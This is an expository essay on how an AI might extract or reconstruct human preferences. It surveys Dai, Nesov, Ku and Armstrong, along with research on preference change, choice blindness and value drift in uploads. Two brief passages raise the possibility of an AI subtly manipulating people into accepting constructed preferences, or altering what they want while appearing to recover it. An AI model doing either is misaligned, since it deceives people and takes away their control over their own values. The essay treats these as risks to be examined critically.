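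Extracting the preferences of the acting part alone gives the quiet post if done on Monday and the anonymous fortune if done on Tuesday. One argument for this approach is that perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. Another is that the acting part controls what the agent does, so it could build an altruistic AI and switch it on before the hidden part had time to delete the altruism. Dai objected that the result depends on when the machine extracts the preferences, and this randomness seemed wrong to him. A commenter replied that people go on wanting things they came to want partly by chance, such as the person they fell in love with. That is a good reason for the man not to disown his love of mathematics, but it gives no reason to choose one day over the other. Another commenter pointed out that if the acting part of a young boy had final control over his values, he would value sweets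 and video games for ever.

A compromise that adds the two parts' scores picks the prize on Monday, with 16 points, and the seat in government on Tuesday, with 17. If the acting part's scores counted more than six times as much as the hidden part's, the compromise would pick what the acting part wants on both days. Somebody therefore has to decide how much each part's scores count, because the scores don't show whether ten points mean as much to one part as to the other. The same problem arose in comparing how much Ben and Anna enjoy tea.

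Dai admitted that he didn't understand the rationale for a compromise. A commenter suggested that if the acting part's goals were closer to the hidden part's, they would need rewriting less often and the agent would suffer less internal conflict. The drawback is that a gap between people's professed and underlying aims often helps them win allies. This explains how the two parts might get along from day to day. Dai then asked whether the acting part would owe the hidden part anything if it could take over completely. The commenter found that hard to imagine, because neither part of a human mind can function without the other.

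### Whether brains have parts like these

Some readers thought the toy model misdescribed people. One compared the conscious mind to a graphics chip, which draws pretty pictures for other people while the rest of the machine does most of the computing. On that view neither part is an agent, and it is confused to ask whose preferences are real. Yudkowsky suggested that the master is dead, meaning that evolution left people with drives that made sense in their ancestors' environment, but nothing with coherent goals operates those drives today. There would then be no second party to compromise with. Dai replied that by "master" he had meant a part of the present mind, not natural selection.

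A later essay in the same forums made a more specific claim, based on a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. According to the essay, at least three systems in the brain compute values that feed into a final choice:

1. A model-based system learns what actions lead to and searches through possible plans.
2. A model-free system stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each result.
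3. A Pavlovian system approaches attractive things and withdraws from unpleasant ones automatically.

The model-free system can go wrong when circumstances change. A simple version updates the stored value V of an action after a reward r by the rule

V ← V + α(r − V)

where α is the learning rate. Suppose a rat has learned that pressing a lever brings cheese worth 10, and α is 0.1. Someone poisons the cheese, so that it is now worth −10. A planner that knew about the poison would stop at once. The model-free value is still 10 and falls to 8 after one poisoned meal, so it takes seven such meals to fall below zero. The Pavlovian system can be even less flexible. In one experiment food moved away from animals that approached it and came closer if they retreated, and they could not help approaching.

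The essay described a temptation to keep the values of the model-based planning system and discard the others as approximations that save computation. For Anna, this might mean keeping her plan to stop smoking and discarding the urge she feels when she sees a cigarette beside her coffee. It would be convenient if the planning system had a consistent utility function, but the essay acknowledged that nobody knew whether it did.

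Yudkowsky distrusted the idea because it was so convenient, and expected somebody to discover that love and friendship had been in the other two systems. Another reader thought that people get much of their enjoyment from unplanned actions, so a world built from their plans might not be much fun to live in. A third argued that natural selection had acted only on the systems' combined output. If the planning system overvalues something and the other systems normally correct for it, discarding them would preserve the error. These are strong reasons not to favor one system's preferences just because that system is tidier than the rest.

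A reader who had seen much of Dayan's chapter also questioned the evidence for three separate systems. The reader thought the chapter inferred them mainly from psychology and behaviour, plus a few standard findings such as cells that signal errors in predicting rewards. The essay's author replied that the full chapter did contain some evidence from brain studies.

Later experiments showed that inferring a person's decision systems from behaviour can mislead. In a common laboratory task, people make two choices in a row to win a reward, and their choices usually look like a mixture of planning and relying on stored values. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found in 2020 that people who received more detailed instructions chose almost entirely as planners would. They also showed that someone who only planned, but misunderstood the task, could appear to be using both methods.

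Brain recordings are better evidence for separate systems, though not necessarily for separate sets of values. Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that mice have two kinds of dopamine signal for learning. One tracks unexpected rewards, and the other tracks unexpected movements. The movement signal strengthens the link between a sound and the action that usually follows it, without representing how good the result is. If part of Anna's smoking works this way, she sometimes smokes with her coffee because she usually does. That part of her behaviour would express no preference, so it would add nothing to weigh in a compromise. These findings also don't suggest that brains contain anything like Dai's hidden part, which has a stable desire for status and power.

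### The circularity objection

Even a complete list of the brain's systems would not show how to combine their preferences. In the discussion with Nesov in 2010, a commenter called Andreas argued that this leads to a circle, because we must know how to combine the systems' preferences to find out what human preference is, but we must already know human preference to decide how they should be combined. His revised version applies to every extraction procedure. It is the circle mentioned earlier, in which our preferences determine which method is correct, but we cannot know them precisely until some method has extracted them.

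Nesov agreed that the preferences themselves cannot settle how they should be combined, since each would only favor the combination that best satisfied it. The number theorist's hidden part would favor whatever combination brought the most status, and his acting part on Tuesday would favor whatever did the most for philanthropy. Each method would therefore produce a preference that endorsed that method, so such endorsement cannot be used to choose between them.

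Nesov's plan to learn first what kind of object a preference is would help only partly, though Andreas himself thought it might dissolve the problem. It would rule out some methods, just as a surveyor who knows that an area is a number of square metres can reject a method that returns a colour. But the three rules for the number theorist could all return the same kind of ranking and still give different results.

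Nesov also recommended accepting a bet. He held that no single method interprets every agent as that agent would prefer, so people have to make a good enough guess, and he saw this as their only chance of preserving what they currently care about. He gave no proof, but the claim is easy to believe if we consider an agent whose strongest wish is that nobody act on any interpretation of it that a method returns. No method can both interpret this agent and satisfy that wish. The example does not show that a method for human beings must fail, since few people are so contrary. And the objection is only that we lack *precise* knowledge of our preferences. Anna knows enough about herself to reject a method that lists eating gravel as her strongest wish, and a reasonable bet may require only a rough test of this kind.

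Nesov later became more sceptical. He had long assumed that a single thing summarises everything people care about and could be extracted for an AI to optimise. He now thought that exact extraction was impossible, because a person can judge any explicit statement of their preference and find it inadequate. An AI built on such a statement would be a fallible rule of thumb, still subject to moral judgement. Another participant objected that a mind is a finite computer, so it should be able to learn what it cares about from a complete description of itself, apart from consequences it has not yet worked out. Dai asked whether there only seemed to be rules of thumb at every level because nobody had looked deeply enough. If Nesov was right, Dai added, the best available plan was equivalent to having a group of uploads improve themselves as well as they could.

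A simpler reply to the circle is that no correct method exists and people should decide for themselves. A commenter on Dai's toy model took this view. He said that if he were the acting part, he would respect the hidden part's wishes only as far as he cared about them. If he met an alien with two such parts, he might help whichever had the more appealing preferences. This breaks the circle, but the acting part is usually the one who decides, and its opinion may change overnight. When someone else decides, as with the alien, the outcome depends on that person's tastes.

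### Ku's system of norms

*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces June Ku's system, which uses the person's own standards to settle such conflicts. The system is written as computer code, although no computer could run it at full scale. The code assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult brains in it, and works roughly as follows.

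1. **Find a decision algorithm.** The system looks for an algorithm, made of beliefs and preferences, that matches the brain's causal structure, gives a compact account of its behaviour, and makes the person as coherent and sensible as possible. It considers the brain's responses to all possible inputs, not just those it has received.
2. **Give the beliefs and preferences a meaning.** The simplest mental states refer only to the occurrence of a sensation. More complex ones combine these, as in "whatever causes this sensation and that one", and so can refer to things outside the head.
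3. **Find the standards the person uses in deciding what to value.** These may include standards for how to decide.
4. **Combine the values of possible later versions of the person.** The versions that best satisfy those standards get the most weight, unless their values have also changed for unrelated reasons.

The requirement to interpret a person as sensible, which philosophers call charity, is a normative assumption. It counts against interpreting Anna as someone who wants to smoke but whose planner always works against that desire.

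Suppose three possible future Annas value a life without cigarettes at 10, 8 and −5, and satisfy her present standards to degrees 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The third may score lowest because craving distorts her reasoning. The plain average of their values is 4.3, while the average weighted by those degrees is (9 + 4 − 0.5) / 1.5, or 8.3. The craving counts for less under Anna's own standards, much as Porter wanted when he proposed idealising a decision procedure by its own criteria.

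The system's output for the number theorist is harder to predict. A desire for status compactly explains both the mathematics and the politics, which favours the hidden part's goals. But the standards he uses when he reflects presumably belong to the acting part, and the hidden part may be able to rewrite those too.

Commenters doubted that anyone could use the system. One pointed to the step that maps each brain to "its rational self's values" and asked how many scientific breakthroughs it would take. Ku answered that the only uncomputable quantity in the code was the length of the shortest description, which a finite approximation could replace. Ku said the rest was computable, though the computation required might be "super-duper exponentially exponential". About 42% of the procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones. Ku later prepared a more readable outline, announced in *New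 MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. Even if the code never runs, it can specify what a practical system should approximate, provided its philosophical assumptions are right.

Dai, who preferred Christiano's construction because it makes fewer philosophical assumptions, questioned Ku about the assumptions Ku had made. He suspected that people's basic norms leave their actual moral views largely undetermined, and that their surroundings, especially the contests for status they take part in, do much to shape them. He asked what the system would do if such contests made many people want to freeze their moral views against further reflection.

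Ku replied that status contests are one of many biases that affect people's views, and that the system follows only correct reasoning from their standards. First-order desires count for little unless those standards endorse them. Ku thought such biases were a worse problem for Christiano's construction, which simulates the whole person, biases included, and so might produce someone who stagnates or slowly goes mad.

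That is a fair criticism of running a person, but it only partly answers Dai. Correct reasoning from Anna's standards will separate her considered views from what her social circle rewards if those standards are detailed enough. Otherwise, it could lead to many different conclusions, and something else must choose among them. A person's standards might also include a determination never to reconsider, which the system could not dismiss as a bias without overruling the person.

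Another critic asked for whom a decision algorithm would be the better explanation. A being that knew the position of every particle could predict Anna perfectly without mentioning her beliefs or wants, so the critic would rather tell such a being to model people by their own standards for having a mind. He also argued that a brain's goals depend on what lies outside it. The same metal spring can switch on a heater or an air conditioner, and nobody can tell which temperature it promotes without following the wires. Ku held that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that a brain can be interpreted as referring to the outside world if it reasons about the causes of its sensations. This would handle Anna's thoughts about cigarettes, but it gives a thermostat a goal about its own sensory state, which is more modest than the goal most people would give it.

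### Armstrong's short questions

Armstrong starts from small comparisons instead of a complete decision algorithm. *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (Future of Life Institute, 2019) describes his approach as leaving most of the inference to the AI, while people supply the assumptions and the method of combining the results.

Few of Anna's preferences are in her mind at any moment, but a question can bring one up. *One-step hypothetical preferences* defines these accessible preferences by what she would think after some short event, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television. She needn't answer aloud. The event prompts her to picture two situations, A and B, and to judge between them. Armstrong writes the judgement as J(A, B), whose sign shows which she prefers and whose size shows how strongly, with

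J(A, B) = −J(B, A)

The event must be short and the first of its kind within a limited period, perhaps a week, so that the AI has little opportunity to change her preferences while claiming to discover them. The question may still be one that is new to her, such as whether a surviving tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Nobody could put every such question to her under these conditions, so the AI has to estimate what she would think.

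Next, the AI works out what the symbols in her mental pictures refer to by finding which features of the world they vary with. It then groups similar comparisons, extends them to new situations and adds them up by weight. Comparisons about very strange situations get less weight. Preferences about preferences adjust the weights before the final sum.

If Anna's wish to breathe easily at sixty has a weight of 5 and her wish for a cigarette with coffee has a weight of 6, the cigarette wins when the weights are just added up. If her wish not to be ruled by cravings halves the second weight, breathing easily wins by 5 to 3. If it reduces that weight by only a tenth, the cigarette still wins, by 5.4 to 5. Armstrong intends this, since a vague ideal shouldn't automatically defeat a strong attachment. But somebody has to decide how much an ideal of a given strength should change a weight.

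For the number theorist, the method would mostly return what the acting part wants during the chosen week, though Armstrong would also count some subconscious attitudes. A week that included Monday night would yield both sets of goals. Armstrong accepts that a short period gives too much weight to passing urges and that a long one leaves more room for drift and manipulation.

One commenter doubted the equation above, because someone can prefer an apple to an orange today and the reverse tomorrow. Armstrong replied that such preferences depend on circumstances, which the description should include. The commenter agreed that this helped, but worried that it was easy to leave out something important, and suspected that nothing in the mind actually is a preference. Another asked whether the questions would reveal hidden preferences or force people to invent them. Armstrong expected a bit of both.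 He thought the answers would contradict each other more often than answers to ordinary questions, but that the pattern of contradictions would be informative. Almost a quarter of people changed their answers when Jenke and King repeated ordinary survey questions, so there may be many contradictions to interpret.

Dai questioned the step that extends comparisons to new situations. He values positive conscious experiences, but he can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one, and he saw no way for standard machine learning to work it out. People seem to extend such ideas by doing philosophy, so he suggested finding out what that involves and teaching it to an AI. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning was inadequate here and assigned the problem to the stage for working out what symbols refer to, which is sensible but doesn't make the problem easier.

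Another criticism was that once the procedure is fixed, there are no "actual preferences" left to check its output against. Armstrong largely accepted this, so he speaks of constructing a preference rather than learning one. This avoids Andreas's circle by giving up the idea of a unique right answer. The result can still be better or worse by standards people already hold, and Armstrong proposes testing whether it avoids outcomes they would regard as disasters.

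The person may still object. Armstrong expects that when an AI tells people what they really prefer, they will almost inevitably say no, partly because they resent being told. He suggested involving them in the construction, and also raised the possibility of a trustworthy AI subtly manipulating them into accepting the result. A reader answered that people who discovered the manipulation would rebel even more. Manipulation would also give the AI the power to change people's values, a power the short questions were supposed to deny it.

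## How far earlier preferences can be recovered from a person's history

An upload of Anna made today would show, at best, what she wants today. She has smoked for twenty years, and much of what she wanted at eighteen has changed. If a machine had manipulated her, or if she regretted the change, the people defining what she wants might prefer to use her earlier preferences, but they would first have to find out what those were.

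Reversing a change of preference can mean two things. An earlier preference is *recoverable* if someone can infer it from the person's present state and records of their past. It is *returnable* if the person could come to hold it again.

Anna's school diary shows that at nine she wanted above all to be a lighthouse keeper. Anyone who reads the diary can recover that preference, but it isn't returnable, because no experience she is likely to have would bring it back. Ben's school served two puddings, and he always hurried to get the one he liked better, but nobody, including Ben, remembers which it was. A few weeks of eating either one would probably give him a taste for it again, so his old preference is returnable whichever it was, but not recoverable.

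Neither sense requires that undoing the original cause would undo the change. Ross and Woodward (2022), in *Irreversible (One-hit) and Reversible (Sustaining) Causation*, call a causal relationship reversible if undoing the change in the cause also undoes the change in the effect. Flipping a switch back turns the light off, but taking away the rock that broke a bottle doesn't mend the bottle. In one of their social examples, wages fall and fewer people marry. Attitudes to marriage then change, so the marriage rate stays low even when wages recover.

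Anna's craving may be like this if her friends got her started by offering her cigarettes and the craving outlasted the friendships. Ross and Woodward also count an effect as irreversible if only something other than the original cause can undo it, as when a falling bookshelf breaks a bone that later heals. So Anna's old indifference to cigarettes could still return, perhaps with the help of nicotine patches, even though losing touch with her friends did not restore it.

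### Running the update map backwards

The rule that takes a person's earlier state and an experience to their later state is an update map. If s is the earlier state, e the experience and s′ the later state, then

u(s, e) = s′

An investigator who knows e can work backwards from s′ to s only if no other earlier state would have led to the same s′.

The rule V ← V + α(r − V), by which the rat with the poisoned cheese updated its stored value, is a simple case. Solving for the earlier value gives

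V_old = (V_new − αr) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.1, a reward of −10 and a present value of 8, the earlier value was (8 + 1) / 0.9 = 10. The calculation can be reversed exactly, but measurement errors limit its use. Each step back divides the error by 0.9, so going back fifty meals multiplies it by about 194. An error of 0.1 in the present value would become an error of about 19 in the original, nearly twice what the cheese was worth. The calculation also needs a record of every reward in between. If α were 1, each reward would completely replace the old value, making it impossible to recover.

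Some experiences leave people with different earlier preferences in much the same state. Someone who loved oysters and someone who was indifferent to them may be equally disgusted by them after eating a bad one. If nobody knows whether a disgusted person ever ate a bad oyster, it is also possible that the person has always hated them.

Even ideal reasoning can erase the past. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, describe the standard rule for learning, called conditioning. After learning that A is true, a person's new probability for anything is their old probability for it given A:

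Q(·) = P(·|A)

Suppose a parcel contains either tea, coffee or cocoa. Ben thinks the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%, while Anna thinks they are 20%, 40% and 40%. They open the parcel, see tea, and both now give tea a probability of almost 100%. If Anna wanted to open the parcel because she expected coffee or cocoa, that reason can't be recovered from her new probabilities. She may remember it, but then her memory is serving as a record.

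### Three bits, of which one is left

Suppose Anna at eighteen had a view on three matters: whether she liked smoking, whether she wanted to live in the city or the country, and whether she wanted children. That makes eight possible combinations. If all eight are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information.

Suppose that twenty years of experience lead from these eight combinations to only two present states, with four combinations leading to each. For example, her present state might still depend on whether she liked smoking at eighteen, while later experience has overwritten her other two views. A perfect scan would then supply 1 bit and leave four combinations. Choosing among those takes another log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which have to come from records because all four combinations lead to exactly the same brain state and no scan can distinguish them.

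A letter in which she longs to leave the city supplies one bit and leaves two possible combinations of preferences. A diary entry about wanting children supplies the last bit. A photograph of her smoking happily at a party adds nothing, because the scan has already settled whether she liked smoking. A record's usefulness depends on how much it adds to the present state and the other records, so a large archive can be less useful than one letter.

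Records can also be wrong. If a friend's memory of such things is right 90% of the time, the friend's report supplies

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.53 bits

instead of a full bit. If two such friends agree and made their mistakes independently, they are right with probability 0.81 / 0.82, or about 99%. If the second friend heard the story from the first, the probability stays at 90%.

The calculation assumed that all eight combinations were equally likely before anyone opened the diary. If most people who resembled Anna at eighteen wanted children, some combinations would have been more likely than others. Such evidence helps in guessing her preferences but does little to distinguish her from her friends. A model based on a long interview with her at eighteen, like those Park and colleagues built, would probably supply both missing bits and much more.

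Recovering all three bits would not by itself return anything to her. She might read the diary with interest and still not want children.

### Why reversible physics does not help

The basic equations of classical and quantum mechanics work in both directions. If a system exchanges nothing with its surroundings, its exact present state determines its past as well as its future. The example is consistent with this because the single present state that its four different pasts lead to is the state of Anna's brain alone. The four pasts would have left the world as a whole in four different states. The information that distinguishes them has spread outside her skull through heat, breath, sound and the chemicals her blood carried away.

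Recovering information that a person's brain has erased and lost as heat is hopeless. At body temperature, erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so each second it gives off nearly 7 × 10²¹ times that minimum. Some of this heat leaves the body as infrared light, and any that escaped into a clear night sky twenty years ago is now twenty light years away, where nothing can catch up with it. The rest has spread through the air and walls of the person's former surroundings. Calculating the brain's past state by running the equations of physics backwards would also need nearly perfect measurements, since small errors in the present state can grow into large errors about the past.

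Ross and Woodward mention a burnt letter as a similar case, since no one could practically gather the combustion products and reconstruct the page. Someone who wants to recover an old preference therefore depends in practice on traces that happen to be stable and readable, such as letters, photographs, receipts and other people's memories.

### Whether choosing changes what people want

Many of these traces are records of choices. Some economists use "preferences" only as shorthand for patterns of choice, so in their view a complete record of Anna's choices at eighteen would give her preferences at that age. Strohmaier and Messerli treat preferences as mental states that cause choices, so in their view the record would only be evidence of her preferences.

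A person's past choices are weaker evidence of their earlier preferences if choices also cause preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that preferences and behaviour influence each other, and that behaviour often comes first and creates a new preference. If Anna bought one brand of cigarettes for years, she may have liked it from the start, or she may have picked it almost at random and grown to like it because she kept buying it.

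Psychologists have often studied how choices change preferences with the free-choice method, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. His participants rated household goods, chose one of two items to keep, and then rated the goods again. The second time, they tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. *Neurochronometry of choice-induced preference changes* (Davydova, Sheronova and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual explanation, cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that a mismatch between what people like and what they have done can lead them to revise what they like.

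In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued that the ratings would move apart even if nobody's preferences ever changed. A rating is an imperfect measure of liking, and a choice is a second measure of the same thing. Suppose Anna's liking for a toaster stays at 6 and her liking for a kettle stays at 4, but on the first day she happens to rate both at 5. When she can keep one, she takes the toaster 80% of the time. Her second ratings average 6 and 4 whatever she took, so the chosen item ends up 2 points ahead if it was the toaster and 2 points behind if it was the kettle. On average, the chosen item gains

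0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 points

on the rejected one. An experimenter could easily take this for a change of preference, although her liking for both items has stayed the same.

Chen and Risen tested the argument by having some participants rate every item twice before choosing. Their ratings of the items they later chose and rejected also moved apart, even though a choice cannot influence ratings given before it. Later researchers used this order as a control. If the gap widens by 1.2 points in the control and by 1.5 points when the choice comes between the two ratings, only the remaining 0.3 points can be an effect of choosing.

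A modest effect does seem to remain. In 2021 Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined about forty studies designed to avoid the problem and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. If two groups with bell-shaped scores differ by that much, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time.

Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan avoided the problem differently in a 2010 study. Their participants believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations whose names flashed up too briefly to read, but no names were shown. After learning which destination they had supposedly picked, they rated it higher than before, although their choice could not have reflected any liking for it. Their ratings did not rise in this way when a computer made the choice for them.

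We can therefore treat Anna's purchases mainly as evidence of what she liked, with a small allowance for how buying things changed her preferences. The allowance should be larger where she was nearly indifferent at first, and perhaps where she made the same choice hundreds of times. Her first purchase of a brand is better evidence of her original taste than her thousandth, and an opinion she gave before choosing is better evidence than one she gave afterwards.

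The size of the allowance also depends on when preferences change. According to Davydova and colleagues, researchers still disagree about whether people revise their preferences during a difficult choice, immediately after it, or when they next see the options. If the revision comes afterwards, the choice still reflects the old preference and only later evidence is affected, but if it comes during the choice, even the first purchase may reflect a preference that didn't exist a minute earlier. Davydova and colleagues propose stimulating the brain with magnetic pulses at different moments during and after a choice to find out when interference prevents the change.

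### Defending a choice one did not make

People's explanations of their choices are an even less reliable record. In a 2005 study of what they called choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of these, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had rejected. Participants noticed at once in only about 13% of the switched trials, and in no more than 26% even when suspicions they voiced later were counted. In the rest, they explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen didn't have.

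In this experiment, the investigator's note of which photograph a participant pointed to was a better record of the choice than the participant's sincere account a few seconds later. So if Anna writes in her diary "I chose the flat because of the light", the entry is good evidence that she chose the flat but poor evidence that she wanted light. The stakes were low, though, and many participants may have had only a slight preference between two strangers' faces. The result doesn't show that someone could persuade Anna in a few seconds that she had never wanted to stop smoking.

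Choice blindness can also extend to moral views. In a study published in 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave people a questionnaire about moral issues and secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after people had answered. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view. In a later study of faces, Johansson and colleagues found that people who had accepted a swapped photograph as their choice were more likely to pick that face when they chose from the same pair again.

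False records can therefore help to create the preferences they describe. If somebody showed Anna a forged letter about her longing for the country, she might agree that she used to feel that way, give reasons, and start to feel that way now. Her agreement would look like independent evidence, but the letter would have caused it. An investigator should therefore question her before showing her the archive. An AI that both keeps the archive and interviews her could change what she wants while appearing to recover her earlier preferences.

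Memory has gaps even when nobody interferes with it. Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish remembering what an experience was like from remembering how one valued it. The first kind of memory is incomplete. Mothers remember that childbirth hurt but often can't remember how the pain felt. If this kind of memory were perfect, people could ride a roller coaster once and then enjoy it again at home. The second kind is also flawed, so Anna may remember her first cigarette but be unable to say reliably how much she liked it.

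### Whether an earlier preference still counts

Sometimes there is no conflict between the earlier and the later person. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, someone who doesn't care which of two lottery tickets they get will want the left one as soon as they learn that it has won. This preference is *derived* from a wish to win and a new belief. The wish to win is *fundamental* if it doesn't rest on any further preference. If Anna gave up her plan to move to the country only because she wrongly thought that rents there had doubled, correcting the mistake would restore her plan. But if her fundamental preferences have changed, correcting her beliefs won't reconcile her preferences with those she had at eighteen.

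Strohmaier and Messerli consider a woman who once dreamed of starting a family with her partner, now prefers to travel, and would probably prefer family life if she had a child. One view, which they attribute to Yoaav Isaacs, is that she should go by her present preferences. One argument for this is that rationality consists in choosing means to one's own ends, and ends she has abandoned or not yet adopted are not hers. Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggests that she ask which of the two preferences she would prefer to have. This works well for Anna, who would rather not want cigarettes, but such higher-order preferences can change too. If the woman's have changed, she faces the same problem in choosing between her present and earlier ones.

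Richard Pettigrew treats her past, present and future selves as a group and averages their utilities. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with the following numbers:

| Self | Weight | Utility of settling down | Utility of travelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Present | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Future | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Travelling wins, but settling down would win if the past self's weight rose above 0.2 and the present self's weight fell by the same amount. The earlier preference can therefore change the result, but only after somebody has decided how much weight to give it.

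Pettigrew gives several reasons for the weights. The woman benefits from sacrifices her past self made, perhaps by saving money for a family, and so owes that self something. She also shares memories, beliefs and values with her other selves, and he thinks those that share more with her present self should count for more. Strohmaier and Messerli report that he wants to avoid the alienation of acting on values one despises. Weighting selves this way is sensible for ordinary ageing, but it gives the wrong result if somebody has manipulated the person. The more thoroughly a machine changed Anna's values, the less she would share with her earlier self, and the less her earlier preferences would count.

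The proposal also requires knowing what the past self wanted. One suggestion is to average over all the pasts that fit the evidence. In the three-bit example, a scan without records leaves four combinations, two in favour of the city and two in favour of the country. Their average favours neither, so her earlier self would have no influence on that question. Strohmaier and Messerli also object that past effort seems to matter because the person really made it. If merely possible pasts counted, the woman would owe something to a past self who might have saved for a family but didn't.

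Franklin and colleagues suggest looking instead at how a change in preferences came about. They argue that people have preferences about how their preferences should form, as well as about what to want. Many people accept changes that come from learning or from deliberately working on their own character, but would object to subliminal messages or an addiction that someone else induced. On this view, there would be a strong case for going by Anna's earlier indifference to cigarettes if a tobacco company got her addicted by methods she would have rejected. Judging such a case requires records of what happened to her, as well as of what she wanted before and after.

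This approach gives better results than asking whether the earlier self would have objected. In the discussion of Wei Dai's toy agent, in which one part of the mind rewrites another's values, a commenter was glad that he had stopped obsessing over video games and thinking girls were icky. But he said that for the boy he had been fifteen years earlier, the change was a disaster, "tantamount to death". Few people would conclude that somebody should have stopped him growing up. The way he changed gives a reason to treat him differently from someone manipulated by a machine, although the boy might object that he did not consent to growing up either.

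### Making an upload smarter

Uploads would make earlier preferences much easier to recover. An engineer could save a copy of an upload's complete state before each change, which would preserve the earlier preferences without any need for letters or diaries. Anyone able to extract an upload's current preferences could extract the earlier ones from the copy. Running the copy would also produce someone who holds those preferences, but it would not restore them to the changed upload, which would keep its current ones.

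In 2010 participants in the alignment forums argued about whether anyone could make uploads smarter without changing what they want. One favoured scanning people, making them more intelligent, and seeing what values they ended up with, which he thought would remove the guesswork. A critic replied that even though we cannot state our preferences precisely, we already know that drifting away from them is bad by their own standard.

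The first participant agreed, but distinguished the preferences people now express from the exact preferences that may lie behind them. Greater intelligence might bring the expressed preferences closer to the exact ones without changing the exact ones, which would be an improvement, or it might change both. He proposed working in small steps, making the best available guess at what people fundamentally want, modifying people accordingly, and guessing again.

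The critic thought the first guess might already be awful. Copying and enhancing a brain could introduce subtle psychological changes, and people have so little insight into their own preferences that they might lose part of what they value at each step without noticing. If each step kept 99% of what mattered and the losses compounded, only 37% would be left after a hundred steps.

The first participant also found it hard to imagine choosing to become an agent with exact, unchanging preferences. The critic answered that nobody was proposing this, and that the idea was to build a tool that makes the world develop as people wish, which might well include continuing to change themselves. The first participant thought a small enough drift in preferences could be worth accepting if it prevented a catastrophe. The critic did not endorse this, but agreed that whoever runs uploads must understand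 the problem of preserving human preferences. He concluded that they disagreed about how likely uploads were to be used safely.

The distinction between expressed and exact preferences is reasonable but hard to apply. Suppose an enhanced upload of Anna no longer cares about her sister. The upload might have realised that Anna never cared, or the enhancement might have destroyed her affection. In either case, the upload could sincerely report that Anna never cared. Engineers could ask the copy saved before the enhancement whether it approves of the result, but it might be unable to follow its successor's reasons, and teaching it to follow them would change it too.

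Another participant in these forums suggested that a person's true preferences are the underlying algorithm that controls how their more visible preferences respond to information and arguments, which this report calls the update map. Anna could then change her mind about almost anything and keep her true preferences, as long as the way she changes her mind stayed the same. This definition allows for ordinary learning, but making her more intelligent would alter the update map itself. And if the same map leads her to different conclusions when she hears the arguments in a different order, it doesn't determine which conclusion she truly prefers.

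Competition could cause values to drift even if every individual change were careful. A forum commenter expected that uploads who modified themselves to grow or copy themselves faster would replace those who kept human values. If such uploads began as 1% of the population and multiplied 10% faster per generation than the others, they would be in the majority after 49 generations, which could pass quickly on fast computers. Others were more hopeful. One thought that the brain's tangled design would make it hard for uploads to improve themselves quickly, and that institutions could use the ease of copying uploads to keep their motives stable.

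### When the copy and the original drift apart

Drift needs no enhancement, since an upload and its original have different experiences from the moment of copying. The online essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* considers whether the two would still be on the same side, and defines two versions of the claim that they would:

- *Weak upload sufficiency* means that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. If it became all-powerful, it would protect her and try to improve her life.
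- *Strong upload sufficiency* means that near-perfect alignment between the two is possible. The emulation could even act purely for what the original wanted before the upload, with no special concern for itself.

The essay expresses confidence in the weak version but gives little argument for it beyond noting that no solid case against it has appeared. It allows that bad treatment could break the bond, for instance if someone ran the upload 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane. It considers the strong version roughly true of some people and false of others, depending largely on how far their values refer to themselves in particular. If Anna wants a mathematical problem solved, her upload can want the same thing, but if she wants to solve it herself, the two may become rivals. They may also come into conflict if she makes her upload work constantly for no reward.

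The essay's main concern about strong sufficiency is that it may not last. Without deliberate countermeasures, an upload made once would drift away from the original person's state of mind and would have to keep studying that person to understand their goals. According to the essay, strong sufficiency would probably decay into the weak kind, or worse, in most cases. Suppose Anna and her upload both start from s₀, but she has experience e₁ and it has experience e₂. The update map then takes them to u(s₀, e₁) and u(s₀, e₂). Even if the upload began as a perfect copy, these states will differ unless the map happens to merge them. At a hundred times normal speed, the upload would live through almost two years for each week of Anna's life.

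The recommended study would solve only part of the problem. By observing Anna closely, the upload could keep her preferences recoverable, because it would know what she wanted at each stage, but knowing them would not make it share them. Someone who relied on the upload to act for Anna would need it to care about serving her even after its own tastes had changed, and that concern is itself a preference that can drift.

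Anna changes as well, so "aligned with the original" could mean aligned with Anna as she was on the day of the scan or as she is now. The essay's strong definition mentions desires from before the upload. Suppose Anna wanted to move to the country on the day of the scan but is happy in the city five years later. An upload that stayed perfectly faithful to her earlier desires would still want to move to the country.
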